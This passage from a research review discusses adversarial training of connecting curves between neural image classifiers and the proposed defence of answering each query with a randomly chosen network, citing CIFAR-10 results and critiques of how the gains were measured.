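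Networks on a curve trained with clean images between an ℓ∞-trained and an ℓ2-trained network resisted neither ℓ∞ nor ℓ2 perturbations well. Wang and colleagues instead train the curve on adversarial images. For each batch, they sample a network from the curve and generate new adversarial images against it. At each step of generating an image, they choose whichever kind of perturbation raises the loss most. They take this rule from multi steepest descent (MSD), an earlier method that trains a single network and serves as the baseline.

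The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy (%). "Worst attack" is the lowest accuracy across the kinds of attack used in training, and "combined attack" is the accuracy under MSD, which mixes them. The last column gives the total epochs for all networks and curves, including those that can train in parallel.

| Method | Kinds of change | Clean images | Worst attack | Combined attack | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
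| MSD, one network | 2 | 81.6 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 200 |
| Robust curve | 2 | 80.9 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 350 |
| Two rounds of curves | 2 | 81.4 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 300 |
| MSD, one network | 3 | 81.4 | 40.1 | 38.2 | 200 |
| Two rounds of curves | 3 | 81.8 | 46.2 | 44.8 | 400 |

In the two-round version, networks from the first curves become starting points for further adversarial training, and a final curve connects the results. The largest gain is 6.1 percentage points under the worst attack, with three kinds of change. With two kinds, a single curve gains 2.3 points under the worst attack but only 0.8 under the combined attack.

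Wang and colleagues describe all the methods as taking 200 epochs, which is true only if the networks train in parallel. Counting every network, the curves took 1.5 to 2 times as much training as the baseline. Adversarial epochs are also slow because the procedure constructs new images for every batch. A faster version trains one network for 50 epochs, then adapts it to each of the other two kinds of change in five more. This reduces training for the first endpoints from 150 epochs to 60, and accuracy under the worst attack is almost the same, at 46.1%.

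Reporting the best point on the curve also favours the method, because the paper does not describe using separate validation images to select it. All the attacks in the evaluation use the network's gradient, so other attacks might lower the scores. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) uses a similar curve between ℓ∞-trained and ℓ1-trained networks, again training on the more damaging kind of change.

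### A different network for each query

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues suggested another defence, which was to answer each of an attacker's queries with a different network from a connecting curve. Another network on the curve might then correctly classify an image made to fool the first. They offered this as an idea for future work and did not test it.

The closest test is a small one by Zhao and colleagues, who made adversarial images for one endpoint of an ordinary curve and gave them to an ensemble of networks chosen at random from the curve. Attack success fell only from 85% to 79%, even though the attacker knew nothing about the curve. The ensemble averaged its members' outputs instead of using one network per query, but the result shows that most of the images fooled the other networks too. Training the curve on adversarial images made little difference.

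Researchers have studied random selection more thoroughly with separately trained networks. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) found that random selection helped less when the attacker made images that a network misclassified with high confidence. The attacker can also train substitute networks on the defender's answers and design images that fool all the substitutes.

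An attacker's best approach against random selection is to look for a single change to the input that fools as many of the possible networks as it can. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows that some attack algorithms can miss such a change, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) notes that attacks adapted to earlier random defences often defeated them, but it also derives conditions under which random selection helps.

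Repeated queries weaken the defence further. If an image fools half the networks on a curve, one attempt succeeds 50% of the time, but at least one of five succeeds 97% of the time. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, notes that an attacker can also repeat a query and combine the answers to recover what the randomness was meant to hide. A defender could always use the same network for the same image, but a slightly altered image might still get a different one.

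None of these studies tests the 2018 proposal against an attacker who knows the curve. The barrier in adversarial loss suggests that an ordinary curve would do badly, since its interior networks are easy to attack. A curve trained on adversarial images would be a better candidate, but Wang and colleagues used such a curve only to find one good network.
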